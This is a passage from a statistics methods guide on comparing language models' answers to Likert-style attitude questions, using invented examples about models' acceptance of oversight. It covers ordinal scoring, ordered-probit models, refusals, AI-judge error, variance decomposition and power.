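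## Scoring ordinal answers

Answers such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no known distances between its categories. The calculations so far have treated these answers as numbers from 1 to 5, so that a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 2 to 3. Researchers choose these distances when they number the answers, and their choice can decide which of two models scores higher.

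### What the numbers 1 to 5 assume

Suppose that on one question about oversight, model A answers 4 ("agree") in every run. Model B answers 5 in 50% of runs, 4 in 30% and 1 in 20%. A's average is 4.0 and B's is 3.9, so A appears slightly more accepting. But if researchers drew one answer from each model at random, B's would be higher 50% of the time, equal 30% of the time and lower 20% of the time.

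B scores one point higher than A in half of its runs and three points lower in a fifth of them. Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends on how the categories are spaced. If researchers score "strongly agree" as 6 instead of 5, B's average rises to 4.4 while A's stays at 4.0. B's average is higher than A's whenever "strongly agree" is worth more than 5.2, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether it is.

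Researchers can check whether a result depends on the spacing by comparing the share of answers at or above each category. If A's share is never smaller than B's and sometimes larger, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, A has the higher average under any scoring in which stronger agreement earns more points. Here, neither model dominates, because A has the larger share at 4 or above (100% against 80%) and B has the larger share at 5 (half against none).

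Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that comparing averages is meaningful only when one distribution dominates the other. In their invented example, 100 students report being sad more often on average than 100 Marines, but more Marines than students are never sad (40 versus 5) and more are always sad (30 versus 20). A rank test, which uses only the order of the answers, would not solve the problem, because it also reduces two differently shaped distributions to a single comparison. The standard is strict, and two similar models may fail it through sampling noise alone, but a clear failure like the one in the example still means the averages leave out something important.

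Some questionnaires have a scoring key that sets the distances between answers. To reconstruct the key of the Political Compass, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked backwards from the coordinates it returned. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also let each answer's contribution to the score depend on the statement, because agreeing with one statement can be a more extreme position than agreeing with another. A key gives every study the same distances, but they may be wrong.

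### The ordered-probit model

An ordered-probit model estimates the distances between categories from the data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain this type of model in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*. Applied to a language model's answers to one question, it works as follows:

1. Assume that each answer comes from a latent score, an unobserved position on a continuous scale of agreement. The latent scores follow a normal distribution with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*.
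2. Divide the latent scale with cut-points. Five categories need four cut-points, *τ*₁ to *τ*₄. A score below *τ*₁ produces "strongly disagree", a score between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ produces "disagree", and so on.
3. Calculate the probability of each category as the area under the normal curve between its two cut-points: P(answer = *k*) = Φ((*τ*ₖ − *μ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *μ*)/*σ*). Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations from its average. The first term is 1 for the highest category, and the second is 0 for the lowest.
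4. Find the values that best fit the observed answers. Both language models share the same cut-points. The latent scale has no natural unit, so researchers fix one language model's *μ* at 0 and its *σ* at 1, and measure the other against it.

Suppose the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, *σ* is 1 for both models, and *μ* is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. B's probability of answering "agree" is then Φ(1) − Φ(0) = 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. The table gives all the probabilities for both models.

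| Model | *μ* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 3.93 |
| B | 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 3.48 |

The latent difference of 0.5 produces a gap of 0.45 points between the two models' average scores. On a milder statement, for which every cut-point is 1.5 lower, the same latent difference gives averages of 4.82 and 4.62. The gap shrinks to 0.20 because both averages are close to the top of the scale.

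For a whole questionnaire, researchers add a term for each question. They can also let the gap between the models vary by question, so that the standard error still includes question noise. They can convert the result back into points, as Kurz (2022) does in *Sum-score effect sizes for multilevel Bayesian cumulative probit models*.

### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at every article mentioning "Likert", the usual name for agree–disagree scales, in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false alarms (different averages when the latent averages are equal), misses (equal averages when the latent averages differ) and reversals (averages in the wrong order).

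All three can happen when one model's latent scores vary more than another's. The four invented models below have the same cut-points as before.

| Model | Latent average (*μ*) | Latent spread (*σ*) | Average on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| F | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.48 |

C scores 0.51 points higher than D, although their latent averages are equal. D's latent scores vary more, and the scale cuts off the high ones at 5 but has room to record most of the low ones. C and F have the same score even though F's latent average is much higher. C scores higher than E but has a lower latent average.

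Real models also differ in spread, even at the same temperature. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gave people and four models the same short scenarios and looked for the temperature at which the variation in each model's answers came closest to the variation in people's. That temperature was 0.4 for Claude 3 and 1.8 for GPT-4o. An ordered-probit model can account for such differences only if it estimates a separate *σ* for each language model, which the standard version does not do.

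There are reasonable arguments for simple averages. An average over many questions can take many more values than a single answer, and it is easy to understand. In simulations, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found that methods based on averages had clear advantages over rank-based ones. They had only a little less power than with continuous measurements, and samples about 25% larger would make up the difference. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues for this treatment in factor analysis, a method for finding the dimensions behind a set of answers. The ordered-probit model also makes its own assumption, that latent scores are normally distributed, and its estimates can be wrong if they are not.

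Whether averaging several ordinal questions reduces these problems depends on the questions, although Liddell and Kruschke reply that it does not solve or even reduce them. If C and D answered 20 questions like the one in the table, C would still lead by 0.51, and the smaller standard error would make the false alarm more convincing. But if half the statements were so extreme that both models usually rejected them, with a latent average of −1.5, C would average 1.52 on those and D 2.03, and the two errors would cancel. Reverse-worded statements do not have this effect, because reversing their scores puts both models back near the top of the scale.

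A small study can report the average gap, provided it also checks the gap with an ordered-probit model or a few other ways of spacing the scores. If model A still has the higher average when "strongly agree" is scored as 6 or "strongly disagree" as 0, the choice of numbers probably doesn't explain the result.

### When a model uses only one or two categories

Some models' answers hardly vary. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's abilities at a temperature of 1.0, and in some conditions all its ratings were identical. On a subset of the questions, its ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports ten questions on which a model without a persona gave the same answer every time.

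An ordered-probit model can estimate a spread only from answers that vary. If A answers 4 in every run, its latent average could lie anywhere between the two cut-points around "agree", and the fit keeps improving as *σ* shrinks towards zero. If neither model ever answers 1, the data contain no information about where the lowest cut-point lies. The software may then fail to find a solution or return an absurd one.

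Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, ran into both problems. Their evidence is indirect, because the language model answered 14 questions about digital skills while playing 1,300 invented Koreans. It chose the lowest of four categories in 0.2–0.3% of answers, compared with 14–22% for real people. A related ordinal model did not converge within 2,000 steps on the language model's answers about computers. Its cut-points for the answers about mobile devices were −14.7, 3.8 and 10.9, compared with −2.3, −0.7 and 3.0 for people's answers.

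Merging the two lowest categories made the calculation work, but when Song and Hong also merged them in the human data, the questionnaire distinguished less well between people. Researchers comparing two models can merge empty categories if they do so in both models' data. They can also use a Bayesian ordered-probit model with a prior that makes extreme cut-points unlikely. If model A's answers are all 4s and model B's are all 3s and 4s, a table of how often each model chose each category may be more informative than either method.

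### Four measures of effect size

The *raw difference* is the gap in points. The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a random answer from one model is higher than a random answer from the other, with ties counted as half. *Cliff's delta* is the share of pairings in which the first model's answer is higher minus the share in which it is lower, so it runs from −1 to 1. The *standardised difference*, or Cohen's *d*, is the gap divided by a standard deviation that combines the spread of both models' answers. For the question on which A always answers 4, the measures disagree about which model is ahead:

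| Measure | Calculation | Result | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 4.0 − 3.9 | 0.10 points | A |
| Standardised difference | 0.10/1.07 | 0.09 | A |
| Probability of superiority | 50% + 30%/2 | 65% | B |
| Cliff's delta | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 | B |

The probability of superiority and Cliff's delta contain the same information, and neither depends on the spacing of the categories. For a questionnaire, researchers should calculate them separately for each question and then average the results, so that they never compare one model's answer about shutdown with another's answer about audits.

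Neither measure is reliable for ranking three or more models, because the results can be circular. Suppose one model always answers 3, a second answers 2 in 60% of runs and 5 in 40%, and a third answers 4 in 60% and 1 in 40%. The first model gives a higher answer than the second in 60% of comparisons, the second gives a higher answer than the third in 64%, and the third gives a higher answer than the first in 60%.

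The standardised difference has a more serious problem when the data come from repeated runs. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) repeats the usual labels for Cohen's *d* (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). These labels are meant for data in which the spread reflects something meaningful, such as how much people differ from one another. But the spread between a model's runs depends largely on its settings. A's overall lead of 0.30 points gives a *d* of 0.6 if the standard deviation between runs is 0.5, and 3.0 if it is 0.1. Lowering the temperature can therefore turn a medium effect into a very large one without changing the models' average answers.

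*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) observed this in models that imitated participants in psychology experiments. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, standardised effects exceeded 4.0 in 12 cases, and the largest was 21.6. In the human studies and their replications, none exceeded 2.0.

The result also depends on what researchers count as a single observation. If individual answers vary by 0.5 between runs, the average of one complete run through 20 questions varies by only 0.5/√20, or 0.11. Dividing A's lead by 0.11 instead of 0.5 gives 2.7 instead of 0.6. If scores are normally distributed, the probability of superiority also rises, from 66% to 98%, as the spread falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Temperature can shift the raw difference too, but only by changing the models' averages. *Standardized or simple effect size* recommends raw differences for most purposes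 in psychology.

### Collapsing answers to agree or disagree

Merging the categories into "agree" and "not agree" avoids assigning distances between them and gives percentages that are easy to explain, but the result depends on which categories count as agreement. On the question where A always answers 4, A leads by 20 percentage points if 4 and 5 both count, but B leads by 50 points if only 5 counts.

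Merging also discards information. In the ordered-probit example with latent averages of 1.0 and 0.5, researchers would need roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as many independent answers to estimate the latent averages equally well if they knew only whether each answer was 4 or above. The loss is more obvious on the milder statement. A and B strongly agree with it 84% and 69% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points, but merging "agree" with "strongly agree" gives 98% and 93%, a difference of only 5.

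*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers matched human annotations much less well on two-point scales, while scales with four or more points gave fairly stable results. It is therefore better to ask on a longer scale and merge the answers afterwards, if at all.

### Refusals and missing answers

A refusal has no value on the scale, so researchers have to decide how to count it. Suppose model B refuses five of the 20 questions and averages 3.50 on the other 15. Model A averages 3.60 on those 15 and 4.40 on the five that B refused, so its average across all 20 is 3.80.

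| Treatment of B's refusals | A's lead |
|---|---|
| Leave out B's missing answers only | 0.30 |
| Leave out the five questions for both models | 0.10 |
| Score each refusal as 3 | 0.43 |
| Score each refusal as 5 | −0.08 |
| Score each refusal as 1 | 0.93 |

Leaving out only B's missing answers means comparing the models on different questions. Leaving out the five questions for both models is fairer, but the result then covers a narrower theme. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded questions that at least one model refused completely, including the two that human respondents skipped most often. One asked respondents to place themselves on a left-right scale, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Deleting questions this way removes contentious topics, on which models may differ most.

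Scoring a refusal as 3 treats it as a moderate opinion. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, object that choosing a middle category is not the same as declining to answer. They let six models respond freely to 105 political statements and used an AI judge to classify the replies. The judge classified 93% of GPT-3.5's replies as avoiding a position, which leaves about eight usable answers per run. Wachter and colleagues modelled refusals first and then fitted an ordinal model to the remaining answers. They concluded that GPT-3.5 was much less partisan than earlier studies had claimed, but because it was free to decline, their result doesn't establish what it would choose if it had to pick an option.

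Recent models refuse less often, but their refusal rates vary. On requests for political content, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. On questions about international conflicts, *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 22% across seven models.

*Framing the Narrative* shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. It measured the gap between Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users. The model initially refused 26% of questions from conservatives and 16% from liberals. The gap was 0.62 points with refusals excluded, 0.58 when a question counted only if both kinds of user got an answer, and 0.55 with refusals scored as neutral. The most extreme assumptions about the missing answers gave a range from −0.05 to 1.15. The three reasonable treatments agree closely, so the gap is probably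 real, but the data can't rule out a gap in the opposite direction.

Refusals can also be the difference a study is looking for. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused. In one of two prompt sets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Deleting the refusals hid this disparity. Including them made the North Koreans look better treated, because most tools that could distinguish between replies rated refusals as unbiased. With the refusals deleted, one AI judge flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.4 times as often as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered that ratio to 2.0.

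Even counting refusals takes care. When Kashif and colleagues searched the replies to their other set of prompts for phrases such as "I can't", the search initially missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Without these, Llama would have appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, instead of 1.76. The researchers recommend reporting refusal rates separately from the scores and using a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer but then answer.

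### What AI judges add

When models answer in free text, an AI judge usually assigns the scores, and its mistakes add error. Random mistakes average out over many answers, and consistent ones cancel in the comparison if they affect both models equally. But suppose the judge scores an answer one point too low whenever a model accepts oversight with caveats. If A adds caveats in 10% of its answers and B in 40%, the judge creates a gap of 0.30 points between their mean scores even if their attitudes are the same.

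*Framing the Narrative* had three AI judges rate about 23,000 free-text answers on a five-point scale. Any two judges agreed on which side of the issue an answer took, or that it was neutral, 61–72% of the time. With Gemma 3 as the judge, switching between the two political sides' terms moved GPT-6 Luna's stance by 0.53 points and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 0.13. With Command A, the shifts were 0.26 and 0.33 points, respectively, so which model looked more sensitive to wording depended on the judge.

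Measures with a cut-off depended even more on the judge. For seven open models, the share of answers that switched sides when the terminology changed was about 8% when scored by two of the judges and 21% when scored by the third. A small difference in scoring can move many answers across the neutral point while hardly changing the average.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The correct label for each item was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect, with this correlation as *ρ*, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were worth 2.0 votes,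 and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never have been wrong together.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *PowerBench* (2026) found something similar when judges decided whether a reply was a refusal, a task closer to attitude research. Its single judge did as well as the best of five others and better than their majority votes.

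Kohli's exact figure may not apply to attitudes, which often have no agreed correct label, and the correlation could be higher or lower. A panel can still be useful when researchers don't know which judge is best, because it limits the influence of one eccentric judge. But they should not treat nine matching scores as nine independent confirmations.

Checking the scores against human ratings is more informative than adding judges. *Framing the Narrative* had three people rate 200 of the answers, and their median rating correlated at 0.85 with the median of the AI judges. The three people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.77, so some disagreement comes from the answers themselves. However, all 200 answers came from open models, on which any two judges agreed about the side 70–78% of the time. They agreed only 40–58% of the time on the three commercial models, and nobody checked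 those scores. Researchers comparing A and B should hand-score a sample from each, without knowing which model wrote which answer, to see whether the judge's errors differ between the two.

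## Combining the sources of noise

Each standard error calculated so far for A's lead omits at least one source of noise. The 0.07 covers only sampling noise. The 0.17 adds wording noise but applies only to the same 20 questions, and the 0.19 allows for new questions but only in the wording the researchers used. A claim about oversight in general needs a standard error that includes every source.

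### Generalizability theory

Psychologists address this problem with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. If several teachers mark several essays by each pupil, a mark depends on the pupil, the teacher and the essay topic, and a school may want to know whether more teachers or more essays would make the marks more dependable. Researchers first run a pilot study to estimate how much each source adds to the variance of a single mark. They then use those estimates to predict how precise the marks would be with any other number of teachers and essays.

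The pilot should be *crossed*, which means that every question appears in every wording, with at least two runs of each combination. If AI judges score the answers, every judge scores all of them. Without crossing, the sources of noise can't be separated. For example, if each wording had its own questions, a larger gap under one wording might be due to its questions.

To compare two models, researchers can apply the theory to the gap between them. The gap in a single pair of answers varies for four reasons:

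- **Questions:** A's lead is larger on some questions than on others, whatever the wording.
- **Wordings:** some wordings, usually of the instruction, raise or lower A's lead on every question.
- **Questions by wordings:** a particular wording changes A's lead on one question but not on the rest.
- **Runs:** both models' answers contain sampling noise.

With *n* questions, *W* wordings of each and *R* runs of each wording, the combined formula is

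variance of the gap = question variance/*n* + wording variance/*W* + question-by-wording variance/(*nW*) + run variance/(*nWR*)

The formula divides each variance by the number of different things averaged over. It omits shifts that both models share because they cancel.

In the oversight example, the run variance is 0.50 (0.25 for each model), and the wording variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The question variance of 0.64 is the variance of the gap across questions that each had only one wording, so it includes the effects of those particular wordings. Suppose 0.48 of it comes from the questions themselves and 0.16 from the interaction between questions and wordings. The table shows what each source contributes to the variance of the gap in four designs, all with 100 answers per model.

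| Design | Questions | Wordings | Questions by wordings | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 1 wording, 5 runs | 0.0240 | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.24 |
| 20 questions, 5 wordings, 1 run | 0.0240 | 0.0045 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.19 |
| 100 questions, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.0048 | 0.0225 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.18 |
| 100 questions spread over 5 wordings, 1 run | 0.0048 | 0.0045 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.13 |

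The original study has a standard error of 0.24, so A's lead of 0.30 is 1.2 standard errors from zero. Replacing the repeated runs with new wordings helps about as much as replacing them with new questions. Doing both nearly halves the standard error. In the last design, each question appears in only one of the five wordings, with 20 questions per wording, so the study needs no more answers than the original.

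If an AI judge scores free-text answers, the formula needs another term for the variance from judges favouring one model over the other, divided by the number of judges. Adding questions does not reduce this term. If a judge's bias typically shifts the gap by 0.20 (a variance of 0.04), using one judge would raise the standard error of the best design from 0.13 to 0.24, and using three would raise it to 0.17.

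### What a pilot can estimate

Suppose A and B first answer ten questions in four wordings, with two runs of each. The researchers average the two runs and subtract B's score from A's. This gives a table of 40 gaps, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. If the true variances are those in the example, the results would on average be as follows:

1. **Runs.** The variance between two runs of the same question in the same wording is 0.25 for each model, which adds up to 0.50.
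2. **Questions by wordings.** From each gap, subtract its row average and its column average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by 27, which is (10 − 1) × (4 − 1). This gives 0.41. Half the run variance (0.25) is still in this figure, because each gap averages two runs. Subtracting it leaves 0.16.
3. **Questions.** The ten row averages have a variance of 0.58. Each covers four wordings, so 0.41/4, or 0.10, of that is leftover noise. Subtracting it leaves 0.48.
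4. **Wordings.** The four column averages have a variance of 0.0635. Each covers ten questions, so 0.041 is leftover noise, and 0.0225 remains.

Statistical software does the same job with a *mixed model*, which can also handle missing answers and uneven designs.

The estimate of the wording variance is by far the least reliable, because it comes from only four column averages and most of the variance among them is leftover noise. If the variances are as assumed and the noise follows a normal distribution, about 40% of pilots this size would produce an estimate of zero or below. Researchers who took that result literally would use a single wording and ignore the source of noise that extra questions cannot reduce.

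*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports more encouraging results for pilots. In simulations under the study's standard assumptions, the method identified the most useful change to the design every time. On real data, a small sample led to the same broad recommendations as a full run eight times its size. But identifying the best change is easier than estimating a standard error. A source of noise with a small variance can also still matter if a study includes only one example of it.

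Using several wordings in the main study is therefore safer, whatever the pilot shows. If the researchers assign questions to wordings at random, they can also calculate the standard error without estimating each variance separately. In the design with 100 questions and five wordings, each wording has its own 20 questions and produces one average gap. The standard deviation of those five gaps, divided by √5, estimates a standard error that includes all four sources of noise.

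With only five gaps, however, the 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. That is 0.35 points, so the interval around A's lead of 0.30 would still include zero. Ten wordings with ten questions each would have a standard error of 0.12 and a multiplier of 2.26, which gives 0.26 points, enough to exclude zero if the lead stayed the same. Writing five more versions of an instruction takes little work.

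### Intervals that get worse with more data

Messing tested how much noise conventional standard errors miss when AI judges score or label text. In the safety and ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. In the ideology application, language models and nine people labelled material by political affinity. Variation between configurations of judge and prompt predicted where the models' labels departed from the people's consensus. This is indirect evidence about models' attitudes, because the models were judging someone else's politics.

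The safety application used AILuminate, a test of whether models' replies to hazardous requests are acceptable. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 prompts, and three AI judges scored the 141 usable replies. The judges rated 94% of replies as safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline cases. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average safety score:

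| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges (some stricter than others) | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Replies by judges | 16.7% |
| Prompt wordings by judges | 12.4% |
| Prompt wordings alone | under 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%, and they still accounted for 68–83% when Messing left out any one judge. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original but would cut the standard error by only another 5%.

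These shares describe the precision of an average score. The 43.8% matters less for a comparison between models, because a judge's overall strictness cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Messing acknowledges that the analysis has no separate term for judges who are stricter with one model than with another. Each "reply" is one model's answer to one prompt, so the replies-by-judges term probably includes some of that favouritism. The formula divides this term by both the number of replies and the number of judges, but favouritism would not average out over more replies.

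Messing tested the effect of sample size using 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same request. Three AI judges scored each contest using five prompts, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. These intervals contained the target about as often as they should with 100 contests per sample, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

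More data made the intervals less reliable because they shrank around the wrong value. As data are added, an average based on one judge and one prompt approaches the result for that combination, however far that is from the results for other combinations. The same would happen in the oversight study if researchers kept adding questions in one wording, with one run of each. An interval that ignored the wording variance of 0.0225 would contain the true gap 90% of the time with 20 questions, 74% with 100 and 49% with 400.

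Messing's intervals, which add the variance between judges and between prompts, contained the target at least 95% of the time. They can be too wide when a researcher wants to know only what these three judges would conclude, because they also allow for other judges. In simulations of that case, they contained the true value 99–100% of the time.

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computer tasks, comes closer to a comparison of two models. Many published intervals on such tests reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing also accounted for variation from using new tasks or a different *harness*, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools. Changing the harness helped some models more than others, typically by about 3.5 percentage points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models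 in the ranking, but with the extra sources included, none was clearly separated.

### Errors that all judges share

Generalizability theory can detect a source of noise only if its effects differ within the pilot, so it misses any mistakes that all the AI judges make. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) shows how large such shared errors can be. In the study, 16 language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, and the ratings were compared with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained observers. Combining the models' ratings, for instance by keeping only unanimous verdicts, weakened the match with learning.

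Pupils' progress depends on many things that transcripts don't record, so the models could not have explained all of the remaining 85%. Even so, the result limits what researchers can conclude from a small variance between judges. A small variance means that a different judge would probably give a similar score, but that score could still be wrong.

### Why estimates of wording noise disagree

Prompt wording accounted for almost none of the variance in Messing's safety application, but other researchers have found that prompts account for a third or a half. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model and measured the originality and number of the ideas.

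In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed standard test questions in ways that should not affect the correct answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or personas. They ran each version once on eight models and measured how often the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Messing analysed one of the same tests, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

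| Study | Outcome | Changes to the prompt | Share of variance due to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Originality | New strategies and small edits | 36% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | New strategies and small edits | 4% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Correct answers, most open models | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | about half |
| Romanou and colleagues | Correct answers, commercial models | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | more than 25% |
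| Messing | MMLU score | Four versions with the same answer format | 2.7% |
| Messing | MMLU score | The same four and one faulty version | 70% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. Five of Haase and colleagues' ten prompts were strategies for getting better ideas, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic suggestions. These are different requests rather than paraphrases. They were about originality and did not mention the number of ideas, so they affected originality but hardly changed the number. An attitude study would get a similar result if it treated "answer as a safety expert" as another wording of a question about oversight.

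Messing's faulty version of MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies were cut off before giving an answer, and scoring them as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it changed the answer format. Accuracy under the other four versions ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

True paraphrases also had little effect in *Brittlebench*. Even the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in seven of the eight models, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Typos and similar damage to words lowered accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier for other models to read. These results are only a loose guide for opinion questions, where a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning.

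The shares of variance also describe different quantities. Romanou and colleagues found that more than half of the variance on MMLU came from changes to the prompt, while Messing put the share at 2.7%. Romanou and colleagues counted individual answers that changed. Messing's figure is for the variance of the average score, where gains on some questions largely cancel losses on others.

In the oversight example, the wording shift of 0.0225 makes up 2% of the variance of the gap in a single pair of answers. It makes up 38% in the average over 20 questions with one wording and five runs, and 66% with 100 questions in one wording. The share grows because averaging reduces the noise from other sources but leaves the wording noise unchanged. A finding that wording explains 2% of the variance therefore justifies using a single wording only if it refers to the average that the researchers plan to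 report.

Leaving out one source of noise can also inflate the estimates for the others. Haase and colleagues used only one task, so their total includes no variation between tasks, and every other source's share is larger. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate the effect of a changed prompt from sampling noise, and they describe their figure as an upper limit. In the oversight example, the same method would attribute 59% of the variance in a single pair of answers to wording, although wording accounts for only 16% and sampling noise for the other 43%. The problem should be smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at a temperature of 0.

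Prompt effects matter in a comparison only when they differ between models. Haase and colleagues estimated the effects that differed separately from those that all the models shared. Shared prompt effects accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, prompt effects that differed between models for 12%, and variation between repeated runs for 11%.

With ten runs of one prompt, the noise in one model's score relative to another's would be 12.1 + 10.6/10, or about 13% of the original variance. Running each of ten prompts once instead would reduce it to (12.1 + 10.6)/10, or about 2%. For the number of ideas, prompts alone explain just 4% of the variance, but the same change would still reduce the noise from about 14% to 4%. A comparison that uses a single prompt can therefore be noisy even when the overall effect of prompts is small.

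In *Brittlebench*, a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This confirms that such changes do not affect all models equally. However, a ranking counts as altered even if only two nearly tied models swap places, and sampling noise could cause some of these swaps.

### Mixed models and the two targets

The researchers still have to decide which sources of noise belong in the standard error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this decision explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's February summary. They call accuracy on a test's exact questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. They compared ways of estimating both, using 22 models and three tests.

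NIST explains that the usual intervals, based on the spread of the question scores, are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, a *generalized linear mixed model*, a mixed model suited to yes-or-no outcomes, can narrow the interval more than repeated runs alone.

In a simple version for an agree/disagree questionnaire, the probability *p* that a model agrees with a statement depends on two numbers:

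log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = model's tendency to agree + statement's tendency to attract agreement

If a model's tendency is 1, it agrees 50% of the time with a statement at −1 and 88% of the time with one at +1. The analysis assumes that the statements' values come from a normal distribution and estimates their spread, which represents question noise. It uses the data more efficiently by combining the answers of all the models, which is why its intervals were narrower in NIST's results. But those intervals are trustworthy only if the assumptions fit. For answers on a 1–5 scale, researchers can add the same kind of question term to an ordered-probit model.

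Mixed models also show whether a study needs more questions or more runs, which average scores alone cannot. The language models that NIST examined averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, which asked about small tables of data, they were consistent on each problem but did much better on some problems than on others, so adding problems would help most. On the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, scores varied less between problems but more between repeated runs of the same problem, so repeated runs would be more useful.

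A linear mixed model for comparing attitudes needs a term that lets the gap between two language models vary by question. Without that term, the analysis assumes that the gap is the same on every question, apart from sampling noise. If A leads widely on shutdown and trails on audits, the analysis treats that pattern as random variation that averages out over all 100 answers. For the original 20 questions with five runs, omitting the term would give a standard error of about 0.09, half the paired value of 0.19. Researchers who used several wordings should also let the gap vary by wording.

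## Power, false findings and claims of no difference

With every source of noise included, the standard error of A's lead is 0.24 in the original design (20 questions in one wording, five runs each) and 0.13 with 100 questions spread over five wordings. Researchers can use these standard errors to work out how large a difference each design would detect, how far to trust a significant result, and whether a result near zero means that two models are alike.

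### How many questions a study needs

A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors (SE) from zero. If the true gap is *δ*, the estimates from repeated studies scatter around *δ*, and 80% of them are higher than *δ* minus 0.84 standard errors. A study therefore has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the threshold:

*δ* − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so *δ* = 2.80 SE

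This *δ* is the minimum detectable difference. Miller fills in the standard error of a paired comparison with *n* questions and *R* runs of each:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √[(question variance + run variance/*R*)/*n*]

Solving for *n* gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen difference:

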